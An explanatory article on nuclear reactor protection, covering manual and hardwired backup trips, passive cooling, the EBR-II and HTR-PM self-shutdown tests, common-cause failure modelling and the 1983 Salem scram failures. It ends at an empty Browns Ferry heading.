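# Manual actuation and hardwired diverse backups in nuclear plant safety systems

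## How does a reactor protection system work, and where do manual controls fit in?

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat of a chain reaction, in which neutrons from splitting uranium atoms split others. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps push high-pressure water past the fuel in the core and on to steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. Instruments measure pressures, temperatures, flows and neutron levels. If one of these goes outside its limits, a reactor protection system automatically shuts the reactor down and, where necessary, starts emergency cooling. In new plants this system is digital. Operators can also do both by hand, using switches, and some plants add a separate backup of a different design because one software fault might disable every copy of the digital system at once.

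After a fault, the plant must stop the chain reaction, carry away the heat that the fuel keeps producing, and keep radioactive material inside the building. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for its staff who review digital designs, divides this work into five critical safety functions typical of today's water-cooled plants: reactivity control, core heat removal, reactor coolant inventory (enough water in the cooling circuit), containment isolation (closing the pipes that pass through the sealed building around the reactor) and containment integrity.

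Stopping the chain reaction takes seconds. Removing heat takes far longer, because the fragments of split atoms are themselves radioactive and go on releasing energy that no control rod can stop. This is decay heat. A textbook approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives it as a share of full power:

P(t) / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year at full power, the formula gives a heat output of about 6.4% of that power one second after shutdown, 1.1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. More detailed calculations put the one-hour figure somewhat higher, so 1 to 1.5% is a fair range. For a core that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that means roughly 190 megawatts at first, 30 to 45 after an hour and about 14 after a day. This heat could still destroy the core later if the crew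 could do nothing beyond stopping the chain reaction.

### From sensor to control rods

The NRC training manual *Instrumentation and Control Systems* traces the whole signal path for the US-APWR, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' design for a large reactor with digital instrumentation and controls. No utility has built one, but the instrumentation is essentially the same as in Mitsubishi's systems for new and modernised plants in Japan.

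Suppose a pipe leaks and pressure in the cooling circuit falls. Four separate sensors on the pressuriser, the tank that sets the circuit's pressure, register the drop. Each belongs to its own train, one of four parallel sets of equipment (other designs use "channel" or "division" for much the same thing). A converter digitises the sensor's signal, and a controller compares it with the setpoint, the limit for that quantity. If the pressure is too low, the train generates a partial trip, which counts as one vote for shutdown, and sends it to the other three trains over isolated data links. Each train counts the votes and signals its own pair of circuit breakers to open if there are votes from at least two of the four sensors.

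Those breakers carry the current that holds the control rods above the core. The eight breakers are in two fire-protected rooms, so that a fire in one room cannot prevent a shutdown. When two or more trains signal their breakers to open, the current stops and the rods fall into the core by gravity, which is called a reactor trip, or scram.

Each breaker has two release devices, either of which can open it. The undervoltage attachment opens the breaker when the attachment loses power, and the shunt trip opens it when the shunt trip receives power. At many American plants, the automatic signal once went only to the undervoltage attachment. After the breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal in 1983, the NRC required plants built by Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox to connect the signal to the shunt trip as well, according to its *Issue 115*.

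Requiring two votes out of four lets the system tolerate one faulty sensor and leaves room for maintenance. If one vote were enough, a single faulty sensor could shut down a healthy plant, and if all four had to agree, a single dead sensor could block a needed shutdown. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes a Westinghouse design with four divisions, in which the logic reverts to two out of three when technicians bypass one channel. An alarm in the control room shows the bypass, and the system does not allow two redundant channels to be bypassed at the same time.

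If each channel has a probability p of failing to respond, the vote fails only when at least three channels fail together, which has probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴. With p at one in a hundred, that is about four in a million. This result holds only if the channels fail independently.

### Starting the emergency equipment

The trip stops the chain reaction. The plant's engineered safety features remove heat and maintain containment. They are pumps that inject water into the cooling circuit, an emergency water supply for the steam generators, sprays inside the containment, and valves that seal it.

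In the US-APWR, the same loss of pressure can also start the emergency equipment, along a parallel path. The four trains of the protection system send their results to four actuation controllers, one for each train of emergency equipment. Each controller applies its own two-out-of-four vote, then sends a single command, such as "start emergency core cooling", to another digital layer, the safety logic system. Software in that layer breaks the command down into instructions for individual pumps and valves.

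A single such command starts the injection pumps and the emergency generators, trips the reactor, shuts off the normal feedwater, starts the emergency feedwater and closes containment valves. If the plant has also lost its connection to the grid, the controllers connect the equipment to the emergency generators in a set order, because starting everything at once could overload them. The command latches, so it runs to completion even if the pressure recovers. Operators cannot override it for the first 160 seconds.

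A trip cuts power to one set of coils, and gravity pulls the control rods into the core. Emergency cooling in a plant like this instead needs power and a lot of moving machinery operating in the right sequence, which is set in software.

### Redundancy, independence and diversity

Engineers call most of this equipment "safety-related", a formal status. The NRC's draft guide *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008) quotes the definition of a safety system from the IEEE, the engineering society whose standards the NRC's regulations adopt. Under that definition, the plant relies on a safety system to keep working during and after the accidents considered in the plant's design. The system's purpose is to keep the cooling circuit intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit a release. Equipment without this status can still be important. For example, the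 US-APWR's backup for a failed protection system is not safety-related.

The layout is based on redundancy, independence and diversity. Redundancy means having several copies of the same equipment, such as the four trains, so that the system can still work if one fails. Independence means the copies share no parts, power or data that could spread a failure from one to another. In the US-APWR, each train has separate power supplies, data links are isolated, and barriers or separate fire areas keep cables apart. Diversity means using different equipment or principles for the same purpose, so that one fault is unlikely to defeat them all.

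The US-APWR has some diversity inside each train. Two controllers run in parallel, using different measurements, so the plant can detect certain accidents in two ways. This helps if one measurement is a poor indicator of the accident. It offers much less protection against a fault in the controllers themselves, because both belong to the same Mitsubishi product line, as do the computers that run the plant from day to day.

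### From relays to software

Older plants had the same basic structure but used different hardware. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* divides the equipment into four segments: instrument rack, logic cabinet, trip breakers and control rods. The rack contains a bistable, a device that changes state when its signal crosses the setpoint. The bistable actuates relays in two logic trains. In each train, a separate circuit card for each kind of trip checks whether enough relays have moved and, if so, sends the signal that opens the breakers.

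Plant owners had practical reasons to replace analogue systems with digital ones. Analogue circuits drift and need recalibration, and spare parts become hard to find as suppliers leave the market. Digital controllers check themselves continuously, and a few fibre-optic links can replace a lot of cable. While the US-APWR is running, technicians can manually test whatever the self-checks miss, and a single failure during the test will not cause a false trip. The NRC staff accept that digital systems bring "significant operational and maintenance benefits", but do not quantify them.

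Digital systems reduced the separation between functions. Functions that once had dedicated hardware now often share controllers, networks, power supplies and screens. More importantly, the redundant trains can run identical copies of the same software. A relay can wear out in one cabinet while the relay in the next still works, but a mistake in the shared program is present in every cabinet from the day of installation. Engineers call this a latent design defect, and it can go unnoticed through years of operation until an unusual combination of conditions triggers it. Because all four trains are reading the same plant, they may well meet those conditions together. Testing cannot rule out such a defect because, as the NRC staff acknowledge, nobody can fully test a digital system unless its design is relatively simple. The result would be a common-cause failure, which the four-in-a-million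 figure does not account for.

### Two kinds of manual switch

Manual controls predate the software in reactor protection systems. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, issued guidance on meeting an IEEE requirement that operators be able to start each protective action by hand at the system level. System-level actuation means starting a whole safety function with one or a few switches instead of operating its pumps and valves one at a time. With digital equipment, designers also had to choose where the wire from the switch should end.

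The US-APWR uses both approaches on one console. Four switches, one per train, trip the reactor manually. Each bypasses its train's digital controller and acts directly on the breakers through both release devices, so the switches would still drop the control rods if every processor in the protection system stopped.

The engineered safety features also have physical switches with their own wires, again separate for each train, but those wires run to digital inputs on the actuation controllers. Each switch has two contacts, and the software must register both before it acts, which guards against a false start from one bad contact. Containment spray requires the operator to work two controls at once. From the controllers, a manual command follows the same digital route as an automatic one. The touch screens for individual pumps and valves also depend on the digital system. The summary of Mitsubishi's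 design in the NRC manual reads, "Minimal conventional switches, only for regulatory compliance."

"Hardwired" is used in more than one sense. In the strict sense, a hardwired control has dedicated wires and switches all the way to the equipment, with no software or data network in the path. The NRC manual applies the term to both sets of switches on the US-APWR console, but only the trip switches meet the strict definition, and an operator could not see that difference by looking at the panel.

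A manual switch that sends its command through the digital protection system can be useful, even though it depends on the system it appears to back up. A crew may see trouble coming before any measurement reaches its setpoint, or the sensors may miss something that the operators can see. In those cases the digital system is healthy, and sending the command through it produces the full sequence of actions in the right order. In the 2008 draft, the NRC staff asked that manual initiation do everything that automatic initiation does, including supporting systems, sequencing and interlocks. They also asked designers to minimize the equipment common to manual and automatic initiation, and to connect manual controls downstream of the digital system's outputs. A designer can easily satisfy both requests when the switch trips the reactor, but they conflict when it starts emergency cooling, because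 the sequencing is inside the equipment that the switch is supposed to avoid.

According to the unedited transcript of a meeting of NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009), Terry Jackson of the NRC staff said that reviews of new reactor designs had found equipment shared by automatic and manual initiation. Charles Brown, who chaired the meeting, thought the old rule about minimizing shared equipment made sense. He argued that anyone worried about failures in the automatic equipment would not want the manual command to pass through all of it. He compared a downstream connection to a switch placed directly in the power lines to the rod mechanisms. The staff proposed letting applicants install either safety-related manual controls plus a separate set that need not be safety-related, or one safety-related set to serve both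 purposes.

That division of labour remains in current guidance. The NRC staff treat manual initiation both as a feature a safety system provides for its own functions and as a possible diverse alternative to automatic initiation. They look for diverse controls to be connected downstream of any equipment the common-cause failure could disable, but do not insist that the controls be hardwired. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* includes both manual controls within the protection system and backup controls that bypass its cabinets.

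Suppose the same software fault disables all four protection trains in a US-APWR during a leak. The trip switches still work, so the crew can drop the control rods. But the core is still producing about 6% of its full-power heat, and the emergency cooling switches do nothing because the software that should read them has failed. The crew now depends on a separate analogue backup system and its panel for cooling.

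## How much can a reactor do for its own safety without power or signals?

The crew in that example could still drop the control rods because that takes no electricity. Cooling the core usually requires electricity, although some reactors can rely for a time on gravity and rising hot water. A few can reduce their own power output when they overheat. Backup systems do not have to command the safety functions that a reactor performs unaided.

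### Letting go of the rods

In a pressurised water reactor, the trip breakers carry current to the electromagnetic grippers that hold up the control rods. A breaker stays closed only while the protection system keeps a voltage on its undervoltage coil. To trip the reactor, the system removes that voltage. The coil then releases a spring-loaded lever, which unlatches the breaker, and the breaker's contacts spring apart. The grippers lose current and the rods fall, reaching the bottom of the core in two or three seconds.

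Engineers call this de-energize-to-trip. Its advantage is that most wiring faults have the same effect as a trip command. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a dead power supply removes the voltage from the coil, and the reactor shuts down even if no one has noticed the fault.

A trip cuts a reactor's fission power within seconds, but decay heat still has to be removed. Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, list the power after a scram at EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor that Argonne National Laboratory ran in Idaho until 1994. Fission power fell from 53.9 megawatts to 8.2 in one second and to 0.7 after a minute. Decay heat, which is estimated here rather than measured, fell only from 3.4 megawatts to 1.5 over the same minute, and it exceeded fission power after about 20 seconds.

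A boiling water reactor, the other common type, makes its steam in the reactor vessel. Its control rods enter from below, against gravity, so designers use stored pressure to drive them in. Each rod has a tank of water pressurised by nitrogen. An inlet valve connects the tank to the underside of the piston that moves the rod, and an outlet valve lets the water above the piston escape into a drain volume. Compressed air holds both valves shut against their springs, and two electrically powered pilot valves keep the air in. The pilot valves vent the air only when both lose power, so one failed supply does not insert a rod. Venting the air lets the springs open the inlet and outlet valves, and the pressurised water drives the rod up into the core within a few seconds.

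Driving control rods in with water pressure takes more working parts than letting them fall, and the displaced water needs somewhere to go. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1980, dozens of rods stopped short because the drain volume meant to receive that water already had water in it.

The breakers of a pressurised water reactor can also fail mechanically. Salem had two in series, either of which could drop every rod. In January 1983, dirt or corrosion jammed the undervoltage device on one breaker at the plant's second unit, according to the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*, an analysis of the unit's event reports. The breaker moved too rarely to clean itself, but the other one opened and the rods fell. A month later, both breakers stuck at the first unit when the undervoltage device, which needs no power to act, jammed. The manual switch still worked because it also sent power to the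 shunt trip, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Boiling water reactors also combine devices that act without power and devices that need it, with extra backup valves that vent the air when they receive power.

De-energize-to-trip protects against faults that cut power but not against faults that leave it on, a further limitation that matters more for digital systems. Two relay contacts can weld together, or a damaged cable can touch another live wire. A processor can freeze while its output still indicates normal operation. Designers guard against a frozen processor with a watchdog timer, a circuit that removes the output if the program stops sending a regular pulse. But a program that keeps running and computes the wrong answer still sends the pulse, so its coil stays energized. The latent software defect described in the previous section could behave this way.

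### Functions that wait for a command

Loss of power is a dependable trigger, but designers cannot use it for every safety function. An electric pump, for example, needs power to run. Valves are better candidates because a spring can open or close a valve when its power or air supply fails, so the designer can choose which position it moves to. Valves on pipes through the containment wall are usually designed to close.

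Depressurisation valves are much harder to make safe on loss of power. After some leaks, the pressure in the cooling circuit stays too high for emergency water to flow in, so the valves must open to release it. But opening one on a healthy reactor creates a leak in the cooling circuit, which is a loss-of-coolant accident. If the valves opened whenever they lost power, an electrical failure would also cause a leak, when the pumps that might replace the lost water could not run.

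A needless reactor trip loses some output but leaves the reactor safer, whereas a needless depressurisation leaves it in more danger. Designers therefore make functions like depressurisation energize-to-actuate, so the valve stays shut until a powered command arrives. They often add a second condition so that one stray signal cannot open it. The drawback is that the function needs a charged battery, an intact wire and a correct command.

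Most of the work for a backup system lies in starting energize-to-actuate functions. A crew can trip the reactor by breaking a circuit almost anywhere between the breaker coils and the grippers, but starting an energize-to-actuate function requires a complete circuit. A backup that avoids the digital system has to supply one.

### The AP1000 and its 72 hours

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to cool itself after an accident without pumps. A large tank of water stands inside the containment, higher than the core, with a heat exchanger submerged in it. Once a valve opens, hot water from the core rises into the exchanger, gives up its heat to the tank, becomes denser and sinks back to the core. This is natural circulation. The pressure that drives it is

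Δp ≈ (ρ_cold − ρ_hot) × g × H

where the two ρ are the densities of the cold and hot water, g is the acceleration due to gravity and H is the height of the exchanger above the core. Take water at 200 °C on one side and 300 °C on the other, and a height of 10 metres, as round numbers for illustration. The result is about 15 kilopascals, roughly a seventh of atmospheric pressure. The main pumps produce dozens of times more, but they have to carry away full power. After a trip, a few per cent of that heat remains and a small flow is enough.

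The water in the tank begins to boil after some hours. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment shell, and most of the water runs back into the tank. Outside the shell, air rises through a gap between the steel and the surrounding concrete building, while water from a tank on the roof runs down the steel and evaporates. Westinghouse claims that the plant can go 72 hours after a design-basis accident with no operator action and no power except batteries, and it sized the roof tank for that period.

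The decay-heat formula from the previous section gives a sense of the quantities. Added up over a time τ after shutdown, it becomes

E / P₀ ≈ 0.0825 × [τ^0.8 − (τ + T)^0.8 + T^0.8]

After a year of operation, the decay heat released in the first 72 hours after shutdown equals about 1,200 seconds of full-power output. The AP1000's core produces 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power, so this is about 4 million megajoules, enough to warm and boil away about 1,600 tonnes of water. The roof tank holds comfortably more than that, but after three days someone has to refill it, using the plant's small auxiliary pumps and generators.

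"Passive" in the nuclear industry means that the cooling needs no pumps and no mains or diesel power. A valve still has to move to start each part of the system, and the valves differ in what they do when power and signals are both lost.

| Function | What has to move | If power and control air disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Natural circulation through the heat exchanger | Air-operated valves | They open |
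| Cold water from make-up tanks beside the circuit | Air-operated valves | They open |
| Water from tanks under nitrogen pressure | Check valves, which the flow itself pushes open | They open once circuit pressure falls |
| Depressurisation, first three stages | Motor-driven valves on batteries | They stay shut |
| Depressurisation, last stage | Valves with a small explosive charge, fired from batteries | They stay shut |
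| Gravity flow from the large tank into the core | Explosive valves, then check valves | They stay shut |
| Water over the containment shell | Air-operated valves on two lines, a motor-driven valve on a third | The first two lines open |

In a blackout with the cooling circuit intact, losing power and air starts the cooling that the plant needs. After a substantial leak, however, gravity can push water into the core only once the pressure has come down. That requires an electrical command to valves that Westinghouse deliberately designed not to open when power is lost. The last-stage valves cannot close again once they have fired, so the company had good reason to make them hard to open by mistake.

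Even valves that open on loss of power share the trip coil's weakness. If a software fault in the protection system keeps them energised, they stay shut and hold back the tank of cold water. A passive plant therefore still benefits from a switch that bypasses the software, although the switch has much less to do because it only has to release or fire a handful of valves. After that, no pump has to keep running and no generator has to pick up its loads in the right order.

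The 72-hour figure comes from calculations and from experiments on parts and scale models, including a quarter-height model of the cooling system at Oregon State University. No utility has tested the whole sequence by putting a working AP1000 through a three-day blackout from full power. Such a test would be risky and expensive, but without it the evidence is less direct than that from the two demonstrations described below.

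### Reactors that lower their own power

In the cases described so far, something has had to insert the rods. Many reactors also have a built-in brake called negative temperature feedback, in which heating lowers the reactivity. Reactivity measures whether a chain reaction is growing or dying away. Power is steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is above zero and falls when it is below zero.

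Rising temperature slows the chain reaction in several ways. Hotter uranium-238 captures a larger share of the neutrons passing through it, which is called the Doppler effect. In a pressurised water reactor, hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium most readily. In a small sodium-cooled reactor like EBR-II, the most useful effect is thermal expansion. The fuel assemblies and the structure around them spread apart slightly, so more neutrons leak out of the core.

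Every pressurised water reactor in service relies on feedback to keep its power stable, but feedback is a poor substitute for the rods. If the rods stay up after the reactor loses its normal feedwater, the water in the circuit heats up, which reduces the power but also makes the water expand and raises the pressure. The NRC's analysis of the Salem failure uses a threshold from a study of Surry, another Westinghouse plant. At high power, reactivity has to fall by at least 7 parts in 100,000 for each degree Fahrenheit of warming to keep the pressure, normally about 2,250 pounds per square inch, below 3,200. Even then, the plant needs emergency feedwater, and boron must be injected into the circuit to absorb neutrons. The most likely route to core damage in the analysis is that the feedwater works but the boron is not injected.

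### EBR-II, April 1986

On 3 April 1986 the staff of EBR-II ran two experiments to test whether feedback alone could shut down a reactor running at full power. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes both.

In the first, the reactor was running at 60 megawatts of heat, close to its rating of 62.5, when operators cut the power to the pumps in the primary and secondary sodium circuits. They had bypassed the scrams that normally respond to a loss of flow. As the pumps ran down over about 95 seconds, the core produced heat faster than the sodium could carry it away. The core expanded as it heated, so more neutrons leaked out and the power fell. Temperatures peaked after about a minute and a half and then fell, without any automatic or operator action during the 15 minutes of recorded data. The sodium temperatures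 measured near the top of the core agreed well with the predictions, and the team found no damage.

The predicted peak cladding temperature for the hottest fuel, allowing for uncertainty, was 802 °C, above the usual limit of 715 °C for such an event. To justify exceeding the limit, the team heated fuel in furnaces and ran one assembly in the reactor at high temperature until its cladding failed. They used the results to work out how long the fuel could safely stay that hot.

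In the second experiment they left the primary pumps running and stopped the secondary sodium, so that heat could no longer reach the steam system. They even reversed the voltage on the secondary pump to cancel the natural flow. Here a short calculation predicts the outcome. Between zero and full power, EBR-II loses 0.30 of a unit of reactivity called the dollar. As the power falls, the reactor gets this reactivity back, and the warming of the sodium that enters the core has to cancel it. Each degree Fahrenheit of that warming removes 0.004 dollars:

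ΔT = 0.30 / 0.004 = 75 °F, or about 42 °C

By the time the incoming sodium had warmed by that much, the chain reaction had stopped. The temperature at the top of the core never rose above its starting value.

This was strong evidence because the team tested a working reactor at full power. The reactor still relied on some powered equipment, however. The 95-second rundown came from new pump controllers, which Planchon and colleagues say were essential to the tests. The controllers kept the sodium moving by using energy stored in spinning motor-generators, through a clutch. Sumner and Wei note that the clutch kept its own power supply. A small auxiliary pump also ran on a battery. In another full-power test, the team switched that pump off but extended the rundown of the main pumps to 300 seconds. Their calculations showed that if the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would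 have needed a scram to stay within its limits.

The engineers had kept a special trip ready, which used four temperature signals from an instrumented fuel assembly and needed two of the four to activate. They also disconnected the motors that move the control rods, because a rod moving outwards by mistake could easily have overpowered the feedback. Disconnecting the motors did not affect the scram. This is perhaps the most important detail of the experiment for anyone thinking about faulty or hostile control systems, because the engineers did not trust the feedback to protect the reactor if the control system pulled out a rod, even though it was enough against a loss of cooling.

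The choice of fuel also limits which reactors the result applies to. EBR-II used metal fuel, which conducts heat well and so runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. Most power reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly and runs far hotter inside. When the power of an oxide-fuelled reactor falls, the fuel cools a lot and the Doppler effect adds a lot of reactivity. The coolant must then get much hotter to cancel it. Planchon and colleagues accept that an oxide-fuelled core tends to respond much less favourably to these accidents. They argue from calculations that large metal-fuelled reactors would behave like their small one.

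The EBR-II tests prove little about water-cooled reactors. Sodium stays liquid at atmospheric pressure up to nearly 900 °C, so EBR-II could overheat for a while without losing its coolant. Water at the temperature of a power reactor stays liquid only under high pressure, and a pressurised water reactor that overheats to the same degree loses its coolant.

### The HTR-PM, August and September 2023

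The HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in eastern China, is a commercial plant with two helium-cooled reactors that drive one turbine. Its fuel consists of graphite spheres the size of billiard balls, each containing thousands of uranium oxide particles coated with layers of carbon and silicon carbide. In 2023 Zhang, Dong and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, tested whether each reactor could lose its decay heat without help, and they published the results in *Joule* (2024).

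GRS, Germany's reactor-safety research organisation, describes the test conditions in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*. Each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat when engineers switched off its power supply. The helium blowers and feedwater pumps stopped, and the engineers isolated the steam generator so that no heat could leave through it. IFLScience reported that the reactors were at full power, but GRS gives the full rating as 250 megawatts, so they were at 80%.

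Duckett's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* reports that temperatures jumped to around 900 °C, then fell and levelled off over the 50 hours of monitoring. The fuel particles can withstand 1,620 °C.

Heat left each core by conduction through the graphite and by radiation from the steel reactor vessel to water-filled panels on the walls of the surrounding cavity. Warm water rises from the panels to an air cooler in a tower, then cools and sinks back without a pump. In a Tsinghua preprint, *Study on the Influence of Ambient Temperature and RPV Temperature*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the system's design capacity as 1.2 megawatts per reactor. The system has three independent sets of panels and coolers, two of which are enough.

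That capacity is only about 0.5% of the full power of a 250-megawatt reactor. By the formula used earlier, decay heat takes roughly a day to fall to that level. Until then, a reactor coming down from full power makes more heat than the panels are designed to remove. The design still works because the surplus goes into hundreds of tonnes of graphite, which warm up slowly.

The cavity cooling needs no power during an accident, but it can still need operators to look after it beforehand. Its water can boil if the vessel gets too hot with too few sets in service. On winter days, when the vessel is fairly cool, the water can freeze and crack the pipes. Xu and colleagues calculated that two sets would prevent boiling even at extreme vessel temperatures, but they warn that operators may have to take one or all of the sets out of service in cold weather.

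The HTR-PM tests dealt only with decay heat in a reactor that was already shut down and still full of coolant. The loss of cooling triggered a scram, so the shutdown rods went in and the feedback did not have to stop the chain reaction alone. The engineers also kept the helium pressure under control to protect the equipment.

Tests on smaller reactors have filled some of the gaps. On 27 March 2024 the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, stopped all the gas circulators of its helium-cooled test reactor, the HTTR, at its full 30 megawatts. The team deliberately kept the control rods out, and the power still fell to about zero. Krüger, Bergerfurth and colleagues (1991) reported on experiments that simulated a loss of coolant at the AVR, a German pebble-bed reactor of 46 megawatts. Together these experiments support the physics fairly well, but they do not test the worst combination, with the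 rods out and the helium gone, at commercial size.

None of this covers air or water getting into the core, either of which can corrode hot graphite. Water can also raise the reactivity, and a leaking steam generator tube would let it in because the water there is at higher pressure than the helium in the reactor. GRS therefore rejects the label "inherently safe" for the plant as a whole and prefers "a reactor with inherently safe characteristics". This seems the better description, since the 2023 tests ruled out overheating in only one kind of accident.

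The result does not transfer to ordinary power reactors either. The HTR-PM's core produces about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for a pressurised water reactor, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. Without cooling, a conventional core would melt long before its heat could escape through the vessel wall. Low power density also raises costs, because the same output requires much more reactor volume. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of electricity from the HTR-PM at about 20% above that of commercial pressurised water plants, and expect mass production to close the gap.

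## How can one fault defeat every redundant channel?

Ordinary power reactors cannot remove their decay heat unaided, so they depend on protection systems to respond when needed. The earlier voting calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but real channels often share a design, a maintenance crew or even a drainpipe.

### The beta-factor model

In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming of General Atomic, an American reactor company, proposed a simple way to put shared failures into the calculation. His beta-factor model splits a channel's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β of the failures hits every channel together, and the rest hit one channel at a time. For four channels with a two-out-of-four vote, the chance that the system fails to trip the reactor is roughly

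P ≈ βp + 4 × [(1 − β)p]³

The second term is the chance that three channels fail separately. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the channels share no failures, β is zero and the trip fails about 4 times in a billion demands. If they share 5% of their failures, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001 and the trip fails about 5 times in 100,000 demands, which is about 12,500 times as often, even though each channel is as reliable as before.

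Almost all of the second result comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of channels, so adding a fifth and sixth channel would make almost no difference. β would have to fall to about 0.0004% for shared failures to become as rare as independent ones, but analysts commonly use values between 1% and 10% for hardware.

A backup does much better than extra channels, even a fairly poor one. Suppose the plant adds a separate system that fails once in 100 demands and has nothing in common with the first. Both fail together with probability

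0.00005 × 0.01 = 0.0000005

or 5 in 10 million. The backup is ten times less reliable than a single channel, yet it reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

Now suppose the backup is only partly independent, and a tenth of the faults that disable the main system also disable the backup. The chance that both fail becomes

0.00005 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01] ≈ 0.0000055

This is about eleven times worse than with a fully independent backup. The plant owner could spend a lot of money to make the backup fail once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100, but that would improve the result only to about 5 in a million. Cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would reduce it to 1 in a million.

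These numbers are illustrative, and the model is crude. It assumes that a shared failure disables every channel, whereas a real one might disable two and spare the others. Analysts also have to estimate β from records of similar equipment, in which shared failures are rare, and no such record would predict the behaviour of an attacker who chose the shared fault deliberately. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, Lochbaum's (2018) history for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that 1970s estimates of the annual risk from a failed scram ranged from one in 1,000 per reactor to well below one in 10 million.

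### Salem, February 1983

Both trip breakers at the first unit of the Salem plant failed to open on an automatic signal twice in three days.

On the evening of 22 February the reactor was at 20% power, starting up after refuelling. Operators were switching its electrical supplies from one set of transformers to another when part of the system lost power. The plant lost a reactor coolant pump, some lighting, and the controls and indications for the feedwater pump in use. Water in a steam generator fell to the level that triggers a trip, and the protection system correctly sent its signal, but neither breaker opened. The control room supervisor had seen the trouble and ordered a manual trip at about the same moment, and the rods fell about three seconds after the automatic signal.

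Nobody noticed the failure. In a letter to Senator Joseph Biden, NRC (1983) explained that the operators were busy with many other alarms and had had a problem with the manual switch. The plant computer had printed a timed list of events, but the staff who reviewed it checked only the order, and the list correctly showed the breakers opening after the trip signal. The 3.6-second gap between the two would have revealed the failure, because working breakers open in a fraction of a second. The plant's procedures did not require anyone to check the timing, and a manager approved a restart the next day.

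Just after midnight on 25 February, at 12% power, low water in a steam generator again triggered a signal and both breakers again stayed shut. This time the operators tripped the reactor 25 seconds later. Technicians traced the fault to the breakers within about two hours. The company discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when it reread the old printout in response to questions from the NRC.

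On both days the manual switch shut the reactor down through the shunt trip. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff's assessment of whether the plant could run again, explains that the shunt trip did not have to meet safety-grade standards. The plant's safety analysis did not rely on it either.

The same maintenance problem affected both breakers at Salem. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on them between their installation in 1976 and January 1983, although it had manuals from the manufacturer that recommended it. After a breaker stuck at the second unit that January, technicians cleaned and lubricated the breakers at the first unit while a Westinghouse representative watched. Neither the technicians nor the representative knew of Westinghouse's 1974 instructions for lubricating them. The work orders described the job as unrelated to safety, so it did not get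 a quality assurance review.

The exact cause of the jamming is less certain. Westinghouse blamed maintenance and ruled out its own design and manufacturing. Franklin Research Center, the NRC's consultant, found several causes that had built up together, including dirt, wear and a lack of lubrication, and noted rough latch surfaces on the original parts. Someone had lubricated the failed devices before either party examined them, which removed some of the evidence. Both breakers had worked properly on 20 February, two days before the first failure, so a successful test gave the staff very little assurance that the breakers would work on the next demand.

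NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions earlier reports of one breaker of this type failing in a pair. These failures were warnings, because one breaker's failure can be evidence of a condition that the other shares. The other breaker had opened each time, however, which presumably made the failures seem less serious.

The NRC later estimated how close the events had come to damaging the core. Its calculation took the failure of both breakers as given and allowed a 10% chance that the operators would not trip the reactor by hand. It then allowed about a 2.3% chance that the remaining protection would fail too, through excessive pressure, loss of emergency feedwater or failure to inject boron:

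0.1 × 0.023 ≈ 0.0023

This gives a conditional core-damage probability of 2.3 in 1,000 for each event and 4.6 in 1,000 for the two together, or about one in 220. These figures are probably too high for what happened, since the NRC used a general model and did not adjust it for the low power. At full power the crew's speed would have mattered more. According to the NRC letter, a manual trip within 30 seconds of a complete loss of feedwater would have prevented any appreciable heating, but a trip after about a minute and a half would have done little to limit the peak pressure.

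Before Salem, the NRC staff assumed that a scram would fail about 3 times in 100,000 demands. According to the letter to Biden, counting Salem would roughly double that figure, and maintenance could make one plant much worse than another. The doubled estimate is close to the result of the beta-factor example by coincidence.

The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000 and let the plant restart. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, was not convinced that his colleagues had found and resolved the underlying causes. The main change at other Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants was to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well, as described earlier. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* adds that the shunt trip became safety-related equipment and that plants had to test their diverse trip features separately. They also had to show how they would analyse an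 unplanned shutdown before restarting.

An NRC task force proposed a diverse scram system for Westinghouse reactors. At an advisory meeting in June 1983, according to NRC minutes, W. Kerr pointed out that the task force had blamed poor maintenance and management, and he asked how a diverse scram system would address that problem. His question was a good one, since a crew that neglects one system may well neglect its replacement. But the same neglect tends to affect different equipment differently, which is why one release device at Salem jammed while the other, inside the same breaker, worked.

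The shunt trip would not have helped if the breaker itself had seized, because both trip devices have to release the same mechanism. In that case, under Salem's emergency procedures, an operator could go to a room two floors below the control room, about a minute away, and switch off the motor-generators that fed current to the breakers.

### Browns Ferry, June 1980

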